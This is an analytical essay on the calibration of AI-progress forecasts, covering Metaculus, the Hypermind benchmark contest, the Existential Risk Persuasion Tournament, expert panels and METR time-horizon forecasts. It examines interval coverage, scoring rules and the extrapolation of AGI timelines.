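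But the overall result combined errors in opposite directions. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, but chance could explain that error. The 95% confidence interval for the average value on benchmark questions did not overlap with the intervals for computing power or papers.

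The forecasts seem to have been centred on the wrong values, too high for some topics and too low for others. The computing result is weak evidence about AI, because several questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the largest misses came from chip prices, which rose because of cryptocurrency mining and supply problems after the pandemic. One such price rise can put several outcomes on the same side of their forecasts.

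The forecast distributions also seem to have been too narrow. Prieto found that when a forecast was too optimistic about progress, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the distributions were well calibrated, only a fifth of the outcomes below the median should fall below the 10th percentile.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test could easily miss this. With 69 outcomes, it rejects at the 5% level only if the largest gap is more than about 16 percentage points. Suppose half of the outcomes fell below their forecast medians, and just over half of those fell below the 10th percentile. Then 18 of the 69 outcomes, or 26%, would be below the 10th percentile, where only 10% should be. That gap of 16.1 points would narrowly avoid rejection, even though a count that high would occur only about once in 9,000 sets if the forecasts were correct and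 the outcomes independent.

### Did Metaculus beat chance?

Prieto concluded that the tournament forecasts only narrowly beat chance. His logarithmic score is positive when a forecast gave the actual outcome a higher probability density than a uniform distribution over the question's range would. About 70% of the forecasts had positive scores. The average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numeric questions on the site.

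Even a perfect forecast can score worse than a uniform distribution on many questions, so a figure of 70% is less damning than it seems. For the sum of two fair dice, a perfect forecast gives each of the totals 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12 less probability than a uniform distribution does. These totals come up a third of the time, so the perfect forecast beats the uniform one on only 67% of throws. Many tournament questions also apparently closed longer before their outcomes than is usual on the site, which would make comparing the averages unfair.

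Metaculus (2023) responded in May to a March analysis that described its yes-or-no forecasts on AI as near chance. Both analyses used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25. The March analysis gave Metaculus a score of 0.237 on a subset of questions. Metaculus calculated scores on all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions of 0.207 for the community forecast and 0.182 for its own weighted forecast.

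A Brier score of 0.207 doesn't necessarily mean poor forecasting, because the score depends on how uncertain the events are as well as on skill. A calibrated forecaster who gives an event a probability of $p$ has an expected score of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.21 at 30% and 0.09 at 10%. In Metaculus's simulations, a perfectly calibrated forecaster giving the community's probabilities would have scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time.

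Metaculus scored forecasts on 88 numeric questions with the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier score over every possible threshold. Lower scores are better. The community scored 0.096, the weighted forecast 0.103 and a uniform distribution 0.172. Resampling the questions gave a probability below 0.1% that luck explained the difference from the uniform distribution.

Metaculus has the stronger argument about chance, but forecasts can do much better than chance and still have intervals that are much too narrow. Suppose outcomes on a scale of 0 to 100 are normally distributed around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and a forecaster gives the right centre but a standard deviation of 5. The forecaster's 90% intervals contain only 59% of outcomes. Yet the forecaster's expected score is 0.061 on the scale Metaculus uses, which is close to the 0.056 of a correct forecast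 and much better than the uniform distribution's 0.093.

Peter Mühlbacher, who co-wrote the analysis, acknowledged in the comments that the community had been overconfident on the numeric AI questions where it did worst. Metaculus's weighted forecast is more extreme than the individual forecasts behind it, because the site tries to correct for people's usual biases. Mühlbacher said this had made the overconfidence worse, so the site's formula may explain some of the narrowness of the tournament's forecast intervals.

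The appendix to Prieto's analysis covers an earlier Metaculus series, from late 2019 and early 2020, whose forecasters were leading users of the site and AI safety experts. Their average score on 11 numeric questions was 1.77, much better than in the tournament, and he found no evidence of bias. The 23 yes-or-no questions gave very weak evidence that they were underconfident. With so few questions, it is hard to say whether these forecasters were better or their questions were easier.

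### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score on each of four AI benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters took part through the platform Hypermind for a prize fund of $5,000 per benchmark, an average of about $20 per forecaster for each question.

| Benchmark | Central forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
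|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to cause errors) | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

If four 90% intervals were correct and independent, two or more would miss about 5% of the time. In both misses, the actual result was above the interval. *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes progress on MATH as much faster than predicted. The best MATH score when the contest began was 6.9%. Measured in log-odds, which account for the 100% limit on scores, the actual improvement was almost four times the forecast improvement.

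The timing of the MATH result was partly luck. Google published the 50.3% score on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. If it had published a day later, the official result would have been much lower, probably below the central forecast, and the contest might have had only one miss. That would be unremarkable, since correct intervals would miss at least one result in four 34% of the time.

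Hypermind's interface caused some of the narrowness by limiting the standard deviation that forecasters could enter. A participant who commented on Steinhardt (2023), *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, recalled that the limit had severely constrained some forecasts. If a limit halved the spread that forecasters wanted, and their preferred spread was right, nominal 90% intervals would cover 59% of outcomes, and the chance of at least two misses in four would be 54%.

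The limit probably mattered more for MMLU than for MATH. Another participant, who had not reached it on MATH, later gave a 90% chance that the MATH result would have been above their 95th percentile even if they could have chosen any distribution. They gave a 40% chance that this freedom would have brought the MMLU result inside the interval. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, to predict the 2026 MATH score on a platform without the limit. Google's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

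The participant who recalled the limit also thought that Hypermind's graph of current scores had drawn uninformed forecasters towards low values. If so, the interface could have lowered the centres of the forecasts as well as narrowing their ranges.

### The later years of the contest

Forecasters could submit new predictions each year. Hypermind's forecasts for June 2023 closed in August 2022, after Google's MATH result. The June 2023 result on MATH was 69.6%, inside the forecast range. The result on MMLU was 86.4%, far above its range; Hypermind's central forecast in July 2022 had been 72.5%. Adding these two results to the first year's four gives three misses in six, which correct and independent intervals would produce 1.6% of the time. That figure is a little too low, because Steinhardt followed up only the two benchmarks he considered most notable, and the first-year results on both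 had fallen outside the forecast intervals.

Other forecasters did better on the same two questions. Steinhardt published his own distributions in July 2022, and the results fell at his 41st percentile for MATH and 66th for MMLU. Metaculus's community forecast was similar and slightly more accurate. Two successes are weak evidence about coverage, however, because intervals that contained only 60% of outcomes would still contain both results 36% of the time.

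Metaculus copied the contest's questions for the remaining years. According to its page *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, they should resolve the same way as Hypermind's. Both *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) and *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022) closed in June but were still unresolved in autumn 2025.

Other evidence indicates that the original forecasts for MATH were too low. In 2021, the central forecasts were 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, with a range of roughly 40% to 60% for 2025. A separate Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. The best score can't fall over time, so by June 2025 it was far above the range, assuming that Hypermind would have accepted the same result. The score had already reached 69.6%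 in June 2023, which is above the central forecasts for 2023 and 2024. It is also above the top of the 2025 range, and the upper limits for earlier years should have been no higher.

Scores on MATH therefore exceeded the original intervals in all four years, but this is closer to one miss than to four, because the first jump alone put the score near what forecasters had expected for 2025. Like Hypermind's forecasters, Alex Wei, who later worked on OpenAI's system for the International Mathematical Olympiad, expected slower progress on mathematics. ZME Science reports that he predicted in 2021 that AI might reach 30% on a mathematics benchmark by 2025.

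### What yes-or-no forecasts can test

A yes-or-no forecast gives a single probability, so it has no interval to test. Researchers can check calibration, for example whether about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen, but poor calibration doesn't show whether the forecaster's underlying distribution was centred in the wrong place or too narrow.

Suppose a forecaster expects a benchmark score to be normally distributed around 60 with a standard deviation of 5, which implies a 2.3% chance of a score above 70. If such events happen 16% of the time, the true centre could be 65, or the true standard deviation could be 10. A tester could not detect that the distribution was too narrow from any number of questions about whether the score would exceed 60, because the forecast would be 50% with either standard deviation. To separate the two errors, the tester needs forecasts for thresholds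 on both sides of the centre.

The July 2021 review included 41 yes-or-no questions about whether something would happen by a certain date, usually within a few months. The community's probabilities added up to 17.5 expected events, but 11 happened. If the probabilities were right and the events independent, the chance of 11 or fewer would be 2.5%. Using the community's 25th-percentile probabilities, which are more cautious, the expected number falls to 13.7 and that chance rises to 25%. The Brier score did not reveal this overestimate, because it was 0.203, almost exactly what perfectly calibrated forecasts with the community's probabilities would get.

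This result suggests that forecasters overestimated progress, whereas the benchmark forecasts underestimated it. Both can be true because a yes-or-no question often resolves to yes only if someone attempts a task or publishes the result in a particular way, and some events didn't happen apparently because nobody tried.

The 2016 survey has a similar problem. AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine-learning researchers how many years it would take for various tasks to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. An analysis in February 2023 assessed which of 32 tasks AI had achieved and compared the results with the median forecasts for five and a half years after the survey, to allow for the year a laboratory might need to achieve a feasible task.

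| Forecast probability that the task would be feasible | Tasks | Judged achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

The researchers' answers implied between 6 and 17 achievements. The analyst's best estimate was about 9, close to the 10 observed. The Brier score was 0.21. It would have worsened to 0.26 if the researchers had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, or to 0.29 if they had expected every task to take two-thirds as long. At face value, the forecasts were centred roughly correctly.

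The count is uncertain, however. The analyst gave a 90% range of 7 to 15 achievements and changed two judgments after readers objected, including whether AI had beaten the best human players of the video game StarCraft. If the expected number was 9 and the outcomes were independent, 15 achievements would be more than two standard deviations above it. Counting only public achievements also makes the total too low, since a laboratory may have been able to do a task that it never attempted.

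The survey produced 80% intervals for when AI would achieve each task, from the year by which it had a 10% chance to the year by which it had a 90% chance. Only one of the 32 intervals, for winning the World Series of Poker, had ended by the cut-off. Measuring coverage for the rest requires waiting for their upper limits to pass and recording when AI first achieved each task, not just whether it had done so by 2023.

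The answers also depended on the wording. When AI Impacts asked researchers how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that AI could write a top-forty song, the median answer was ten. When it asked for the probability within ten years, the median was 27.5%. These answers can't both describe the same distribution, so the coverage of any interval would depend partly on which form of the question AI Impacts used.

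### Separating narrow intervals from errors in a growth rate

Of these results, the 16 numeric questions are the best evidence that forecast intervals were too narrow, because the outcomes fell both above and below the forecasts and the questions covered many subjects. The MATH result points more to a forecast centred on the wrong value. So do the tournament results, where the errors ran in opposite directions on different topics. For MMLU, it is harder to tell how much of the error came from centring the forecast too low and how much came from the interface's limit on its width.

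Ignoring parameter uncertainty could contribute to either pattern, but it would not normally produce a shortfall as large as the one in the 16 questions. For a random walk fitted to five yearly changes, a 50% plug-in interval covers the outcome 43% of the time one year ahead and 34% of the time five years ahead. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of two or fewer hits in 16 would be 1% at the one-year coverage rate and 5% at the five-year rate. The forecasters probably left out other uncertainties besides the growth rate, such as whether people would keep using a benchmark.

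Undercoverage from an uncertain growth rate should usually get worse with lead time. Prieto found no relation between lead time and the logarithmic score in the tournament, but this is weak evidence against parameter error. The 95% confidence interval for the slope was −0.002 to 0.002 per day, so the score could rise or fall by about 0.7 per year of lead time, which is as large as the average score. The score also depends on how wide a range each question allowed, so even a slope of zero wouldn't show that coverage was the same at every lead time.

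Forecasters had almost no trend to fit on MATH, because the benchmark was new and the only published results came from two generations of OpenAI's language models. A straight line fits any two points exactly, leaving no scatter from which to estimate the uncertainty in its slope. The history of other benchmarks would have been more useful. For example, on LAMBADA, an older test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year.

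Steinhardt's second-year forecast shows how much judgmental reasoning can differ from estimating a parameter. Besides looking at trends, he listed ways models might improve on MATH and guessed how much each would add, such as 5 percentage points for training on more mathematical data. The final score was close to what he expected, but for partly different reasons. The record-setting model had less specialised mathematical training than its predecessor, and he had forgotten to consider that larger models would also learn from more general data. A formula for parameter uncertainty would account for errors in his guesses only if he had estimated the gains from a sample, and it wouldn't account for a factor he had left off the list.

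Parameter uncertainty should be easier to isolate in the tournament's questions about papers, because monthly counts go back many years. A tester could hindcast with a fitted trend and compare its plug-in and corrected intervals with the crowd's. The model would need to include seasonal effects, since Prieto suspects that conference deadlines affect the six-month totals more than underlying growth does.

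## How expert panels and surveys fared from 2022 to 2026

Hypermind and Metaculus mostly published one combined forecast per question, so readers can infer little about individual members' intervals. Since 2022, organisers of several panels and surveys have asked specialists for percentiles, and one group has counted how many respondents' intervals contained the outcome.

### The 2022 tournament

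The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. They forecast risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and earned rewards for accuracy and for persuading each other. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes by mid-2025.

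Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to results on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a reading test with long passages), and to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as it did in July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts in the field | Interval level needed | Superforecasters | Interval level needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 57% | 9.3% | 81% |
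| MMLU | 25% | 50% | 7.2% | 86% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 13% | 20.1% | 60% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 83% | 2.3% | 95% |

The "level needed" columns are calculated on the assumption that each probability is for progress at least as fast as what happened. For a tail probability of $p$, the narrowest central interval that includes the outcome has a nominal level of $1-2p$. A central 80% interval leaves out 10% at each end, so an outcome with a tail probability of 9.3% is outside it but inside a central 90% interval.

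On this reading, the superforecasters' 80% intervals contained one of the four outcomes and their 90% intervals contained three. The experts' 80% intervals contained three and their 90% intervals contained all four. If 80% intervals are calibrated and their misses are independent, they contain at most one of four outcomes 2.7% of the time. That rises to 10% if the misses have a correlation of 0.3. Some correlation is likely, since a better language model tends to score higher on all three tests.

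### Are these tail probabilities?

The institute describes the figures only as probabilities assigned to the achieved outcomes. The figures are probably tail probabilities, because a continuous distribution assigns almost no probability to any exact score.

The 21.4% figure for MATH is harder to reconcile with other evidence. According to *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, the AI experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. Barnett's Metaculus question on the same benchmark resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. If the tournament used that result, the experts' probability of a score at least that high should be about 5%, not 21.4%. A normal distribution with their median and 95th percentile puts 21.4% of its probability above a score of about 87%.

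The tournament may have resolved on a lower score. The rules for MATH were already in dispute in 2023, when GPT-4 reached 84.3% by running code. One commenter argued this shouldn't count because the benchmark's designers had assumed nobody would have a calculator.

Another possibility is that the institute averaged the forecasters' tail probabilities instead of reading the tail from the group's median percentiles. An average can hide many misses. If one forecaster in five were certain that a score would be reached and the other four thought it impossible, the average would be 20%, and the conversion would place the outcome well inside an 80% interval despite the four misses.

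For some of the AI questions, participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, and the organisers reported the median answer for each. Hadshar warns in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* that the range between a group's median 5th and median 95th percentiles isn't comparable to an ordinary interval. If three people give ranges of 40 to 50, 60 to 70 and 80 to 90, the median limits are 60 and 70. The group's range is then as narrow as each member's and doesn't reflect their disagreement.

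The experts' figures may also come from very few people. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that only five AI specialists answered one of the tournament's questions about advanced AI, and only nine answered another. With five answers, the median can move a lot if one person changes their mind.

### What else the tournament showed

The superforecasters' first forecasts on MATH were much worse than their final ones. Their first 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, which the best score had passed by June 2023. They had not anticipated Google's mid-2022 result, which came close to the deadline for first-stage forecasts, and their final forecasts improved largely because they had seen it.

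In August 2023, Steinhardt estimated how well the final forecasts would do by comparing them with those of Metaculus users, who had an extra year of information. The Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH result would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the MMLU result would. For the experts' 95th percentiles, the chances were 15% for MATH and 30% for MMLU. All four chances were above the intended 5%. If the institute's figures are tail probabilities, neither result exceeded either group's 95th percentile, though the MMLU result came close to the superforecasters'.

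One question shows how an uncertain growth rate affects a judgmental forecast. Participants had to predict how much more efficient the training of image classifiers would become relative to AlexNet, a 2012 system. The published record showed a 44-fold gain over seven years. One team extended that rate and got 382-fold by 2024 and 9,768-fold by 2030. Another team pointed out that the record contained only a few data points and rarely changed. If the number of doublings per year were a fifth lower after those seven years, the 2024 figure would fall by about a third and the 2030 figure by about two thirds.

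Across all 38 questions, individual participants did no better than the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly, which favoured both rules. The groups' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual ones, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

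Forecasters erred in the other direction on climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. As in the earlier Metaculus tournament, the forecasts were off-centre in opposite directions on different subjects. This comparison uses only medians and outcomes, so it can't show whether the intervals were also too narrow.

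### The survey on 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, asked people around the end of 2024 to make forecasts for 2025. Most of the 421 respondents had heard of the survey through the site's newsletter or posts on X. The respondents were fairly junior, and half thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030.

Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the outcomes. Between a third and two fifths of those answering each question also gave a valid 80% interval, which was optional. The last column is the best direct evidence on coverage from any of these panels.

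| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when respondents forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human baseline = 1) | 0.60, later 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
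| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but nearly a quarter of the respondents' intervals did not contain the result. Only 13% of the intervals for SWE-bench Verified missed, although the median was seven points too high. An accurate median requires only that about half the respondents guess too high and half too low. If their central forecasts for FrontierMath were spread evenly from 20% to 60%, and each interval extended three points either side, the median would be 40%, but only 15% of the intervals would contain the actual score of 40.7%.

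The accuracy of the FrontierMath median was also partly due to timing. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was around 10% above it. The combined median was closer to the result than either.

About 702 of the 906 intervals, or 77.5%, contained the outcome. That is close to 80%, and much better than the Metaculus community did with its 50% ranges, which contained 2 of 16 outcomes. The share was 81% on the five benchmarks and 65% on revenue and public opinion.

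These are not 906 separate tests, because everyone answering a question faced the same outcome. If all the respondents had submitted the same interval, the share for each question would have been 0% or 100%, even if the intervals were well calibrated. Treating the seven shares as seven observations is safer, and gives an average of 76.7% with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 87%. This still assumes that the questions are independent, but Epoch AI notes that scores on the benchmarks tend to rise together.

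There are two other reasons for caution. People who chose to give an interval may have thought harder about uncertainty than those who didn't. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, so the share for that benchmark may be based on the old figure. Without OSWorld, the overall share is 76%.

The revenue forecast did worst, and it was also the forecast most like extending a trend from a short record. Many respondents said they had assumed growth of two or three times a year. The survey gave them a starting value of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's starting value, and the same multiple of the true figure would have been $21.8 billion. Actual growth was about 4.8 times, so on a logarithmic scale, roughly half of the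 error came from the outdated starting value and half from underestimating growth.

Correcting for parameter uncertainty would not have accounted for the outdated starting value. Epoch AI also considered whether respondents had confused annualised revenue with total revenue for the year, but there was little sign of this in the respondents' written reasons.

Doing well in one year's survey is weak evidence that a forecaster will do well in the next. Cotra came third in one survey. A year later she forecast what METR's time horizon would be at the end of 2026, and within weeks she thought her forecast was much too low.

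### Overconfidence before the outcome is known

In November 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini published *You should forecast the future of AI*, with forecasting questions for readers to answer. He observed that many people held very confident opinions about where AI was going, and he thought they would have been just as confident if asked five years earlier.

Answers to questions like his can reveal overconfidence before the outcome is known. If two people's 90% intervals for the same quantity don't overlap, at most one can be right. If a group splits into two equal camps whose intervals don't overlap, at most half of its members can be right. More generally, a tester can count how many intervals contain each possible value, and the highest count is the maximum number of intervals that could be correct.

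When two forecasters' 90% intervals don't overlap, at least one interval must miss the outcome. Well-calibrated forecasters each miss 10% of the time, so their intervals can fail to overlap on at most 20% of questions. A single case doesn't prove that either forecaster is overconfident.

The check can detect a problem but can't rule one out. In the survey on 2025, 87% of the intervals for SWE-bench Verified shared a value because they contained the outcome. They would have passed the check in advance, but so would a set of intervals that all shared a value and missed the outcome.

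Squared errors give a similar check when a panel reports full distributions. Let $m_i$ be the mean of forecaster $i$'s distribution, $\bar{m}$ the average of those means and $y$ the outcome. Then

$$\text{average of }(y-m_i)^2=(y-\bar{m})^2+\text{variance of the } m_i.$$

The last term is disagreement, the variance of the members' forecasts, which is known before the outcome. Even if the panel's average turns out to be exactly right, the members' average squared error will equal that variance. If the members disagree by more than their stated uncertainty, they are overconfident on average.

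### Disagreement and uncertainty in the expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025, comes close to that limit. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three surveys of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations. For most quantities, each expert gives a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, which define a central 50% interval.

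Murphy and colleagues pooled these answers into one distribution for each question. Across all questions, 49% of the variation came from individual experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. If these are shares of variance, the experts' average squared error will be at least slightly larger than their stated variance, even if the panel's average is exactly right on every question. Any error in that average makes the typical expert more overconfident. But a minority with extreme views could account for much of the disagreement, in which case most of the panel might still have reasonable intervals.

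Coverage therefore depends heavily on which range a reader uses. If the distributions are normal and outcomes vary as much as the pooled distribution implies, a range from the panel's median lower quartile to its median upper quartile would contain only 36% of outcomes instead of 50%. A typical expert's own range would contain about 30%, because that expert's centre also differs from the panel's.

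The bands in the panel's main graphs run between percentiles of the experts' central forecasts, so they show only how much the experts disagree. Murphy and colleagues state that the bands are not confidence intervals. If every expert gave the same median, the bands would have no width, even if every expert was very unsure of it.

Experts disagreed with one another about drug discovery. A quarter gave a central forecast that drugs discovered by AI would account for more than half of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter gave a central forecast of less than 10%. Individual experts were also uncertain, as their forecasts for AI at work show. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030 and gave a 75% chance that the figure would be at least 9%.

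The forecasts for work hours will be hard to score. Experts saw a baseline of 2% from an early version of a paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. An expert who expected a ninefold rise would have forecast 18% from the first baseline and 37% from the second. As with AI companies' revenue, an outcome above the interval could result from a baseline that was too low as much as from fast growth.

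### The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon

Most of the panel's first forecasts are for 2030 or 2040, but one from its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, is for the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results. The question used METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes 80% of the time, which is much shorter than the same system's 50% time horizon.

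| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for reaching 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| General public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The longest 80% time horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The range from 3 to 3.5 hours reflects how closely the three groups agreed rather than how uncertain anyone was, so it is not a forecast interval.

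The experts' median implies growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between the survey's launch and the end of the year, a doubling time of about seven months. This matches METR's original long-run trend, though the experts may not have extrapolated from it. METR's faster estimate, a doubling time of 131 days based on systems released since 2023, would have given 5.8 hours.

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The record can't fall unless METR revises it, so at least half of the public's central forecasts were already too low. The experts' median would be right only if the record rose by less than 10% in almost eight months. Even with a seven-month doubling time, it would reach 6.7 hours over the same period.

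The question stays open until the end of December, but the experts' median is very probably too low. If GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week on METR's newer tasks means 40 hours at 50% success, its 80% time horizon would have to be about twelve times shorter to fall below 3.4 hours. Mythos's 50% time horizon was at least 16 hours, which is at least five times its 80% time horizon. A ratio of five would put Astra's 80% time horizon at 8 hours, a level that the median expert gave an even chance of being reached by 2030. This is a rough inference from one model's ratio, measured on a different set of tasks.

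A median that is too low does not by itself show whether coverage is poor. An expert with a 75th percentile of 10 hours could still be right, while one with a 75th percentile of 3 hours missed within three weeks. The result will be only one test of the panel, however many panelists get it right.

### If the measurement stops

Scoring a forecast requires someone to keep measuring the outcome. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR wrote that even its enlarged task suite was nearly saturated and that measuring stronger systems would require longer tasks. METR also warns that it may not have a figure for a system until some time after release, so a forecast with a fixed closing date could close before the figure is available.

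The survey on 2025 asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings in four areas, including AI's ability to persuade people. The median respondent gave persuasion a 40% chance of going from medium to high, but the organisers could not score this forecast because OpenAI removed the category from its framework in April 2025. The other three ratings all rose, after median forecasts of 60%, 65% and 30%.

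Dropping one persuasion question does little to bias a coverage test, because OpenAI's decision may not have depended on what the rating would have been. Excluding time horizons because they are too long for METR to measure biases the test more.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% interval of 6 to 24 hours for a time horizon, with a median of 12, and the forecast distribution is correct and normal on a logarithmic scale. If nobody can measure time horizons above 16 hours and the organisers void questions with outcomes above that limit, 39% of outcomes are excluded. Of the rest, 59% fall inside the interval, 41% fall below it and none fall above it. The forecaster would appear to have coverage above 50%, and every miss would suggest too much optimism about AI progress.

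Organisers could instead use the last reliable measurement as the outcome. If that measurement were 16 hours and the true time horizon were 30 hours, they would count an interval of 6 to 24 hours as a hit even though it missed the true value. Switching to a new task suite avoids both problems, but the organisers would need to measure at least a few systems on both suites to find out how much of the change in measured time horizon came from the tasks.

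## Whether short-range coverage bears on forecasts of AGI dates

Many people forecast AI progress because they want to know when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which the research organisation RAND published in April 2026, defines AGI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the term and forecasts narrower milestones:

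- An Automated Coder could replace an AI company's entire coding staff.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher could replace its human researchers as well.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what the group means by "AGI" in its graphs.

The definition of AGI can change the forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of human jobs.

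### What a good short record can show

The RAND review doubts that anyone can assess calibration on AGI dates. AGI hasn't arrived, so there is no outcome to compare the forecasts with. Good calibration on precise questions about next year's benchmark scores also may not carry over to a vague milestone many years away. Partly for these reasons, the review rates specific AGI dates as a weak signal.

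One reply is that long forecasts rest on the same trends as short ones. If a forecaster's intervals for a trend are too narrow one year ahead, there is little reason to trust them ten years ahead. Success at short range is weaker evidence than failure, because an AGI forecast needs further assumptions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a method works at short range and, if it does, a 40% chance that it also works for AGI. The chance that it works for AGI is then 20%. A good short-range record can raise that chance to 40% at most, while a clear failure lowers it almost to zero.

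Short forecasts are also a poor test for parameter error. In the earlier example based on Moss's estimate of METR's trend, error in the slope contributed 10% of the variance nine months ahead and 77% four years ahead. If a forecaster left that error out, nominal 95% intervals would cover the outcome about 94% of the time at nine months and 65% at four years. Detecting the nine-month shortfall reliably would take roughly 2,000 independent forecasts.

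The AI Futures Project already uses short-range results to adjust its long-range forecasts. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

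Most other forecasters underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Such comparisons can help correct the centre of a long-range forecast, but not the width of its interval.

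### A model with one very influential parameter

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model first extends METR's trend to the time horizon that an Automated Coder might need. It then adjusts for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI speeding up AI research, and for later doublings of the time horizon becoming easier or harder.

As in Kwa's smaller version, the parameters vary between runs, so this isn't a plug-in method. But an analyst who holds one influential parameter fixed can still lose most of the uncertainty. Suppose the next doubling takes five months and an Automated Coder is 15 doublings away:

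| Each doubling takes | Time for 4 doublings | Time for 15 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 17 months | 3.3 years |
| The same time | 20 months | 6.3 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 23 months | 13.2 years |

After four doublings, neighbouring rows are only about three months apart, a gap that ordinary scatter between systems could hide, but after 15 the fastest and slowest cases are ten years apart. The real model applies this parameter to growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, so the dates also depend on how fast effective compute grows.

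Kwa said this parameter could move the date of automated coding by about two decades in the full model. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, preferred a trend in which doublings get easier. When he switched to constant doublings and kept his other parameters, the date moved five years later, to 2034. Constant doublings at the recent pace of about four months gave 2030.

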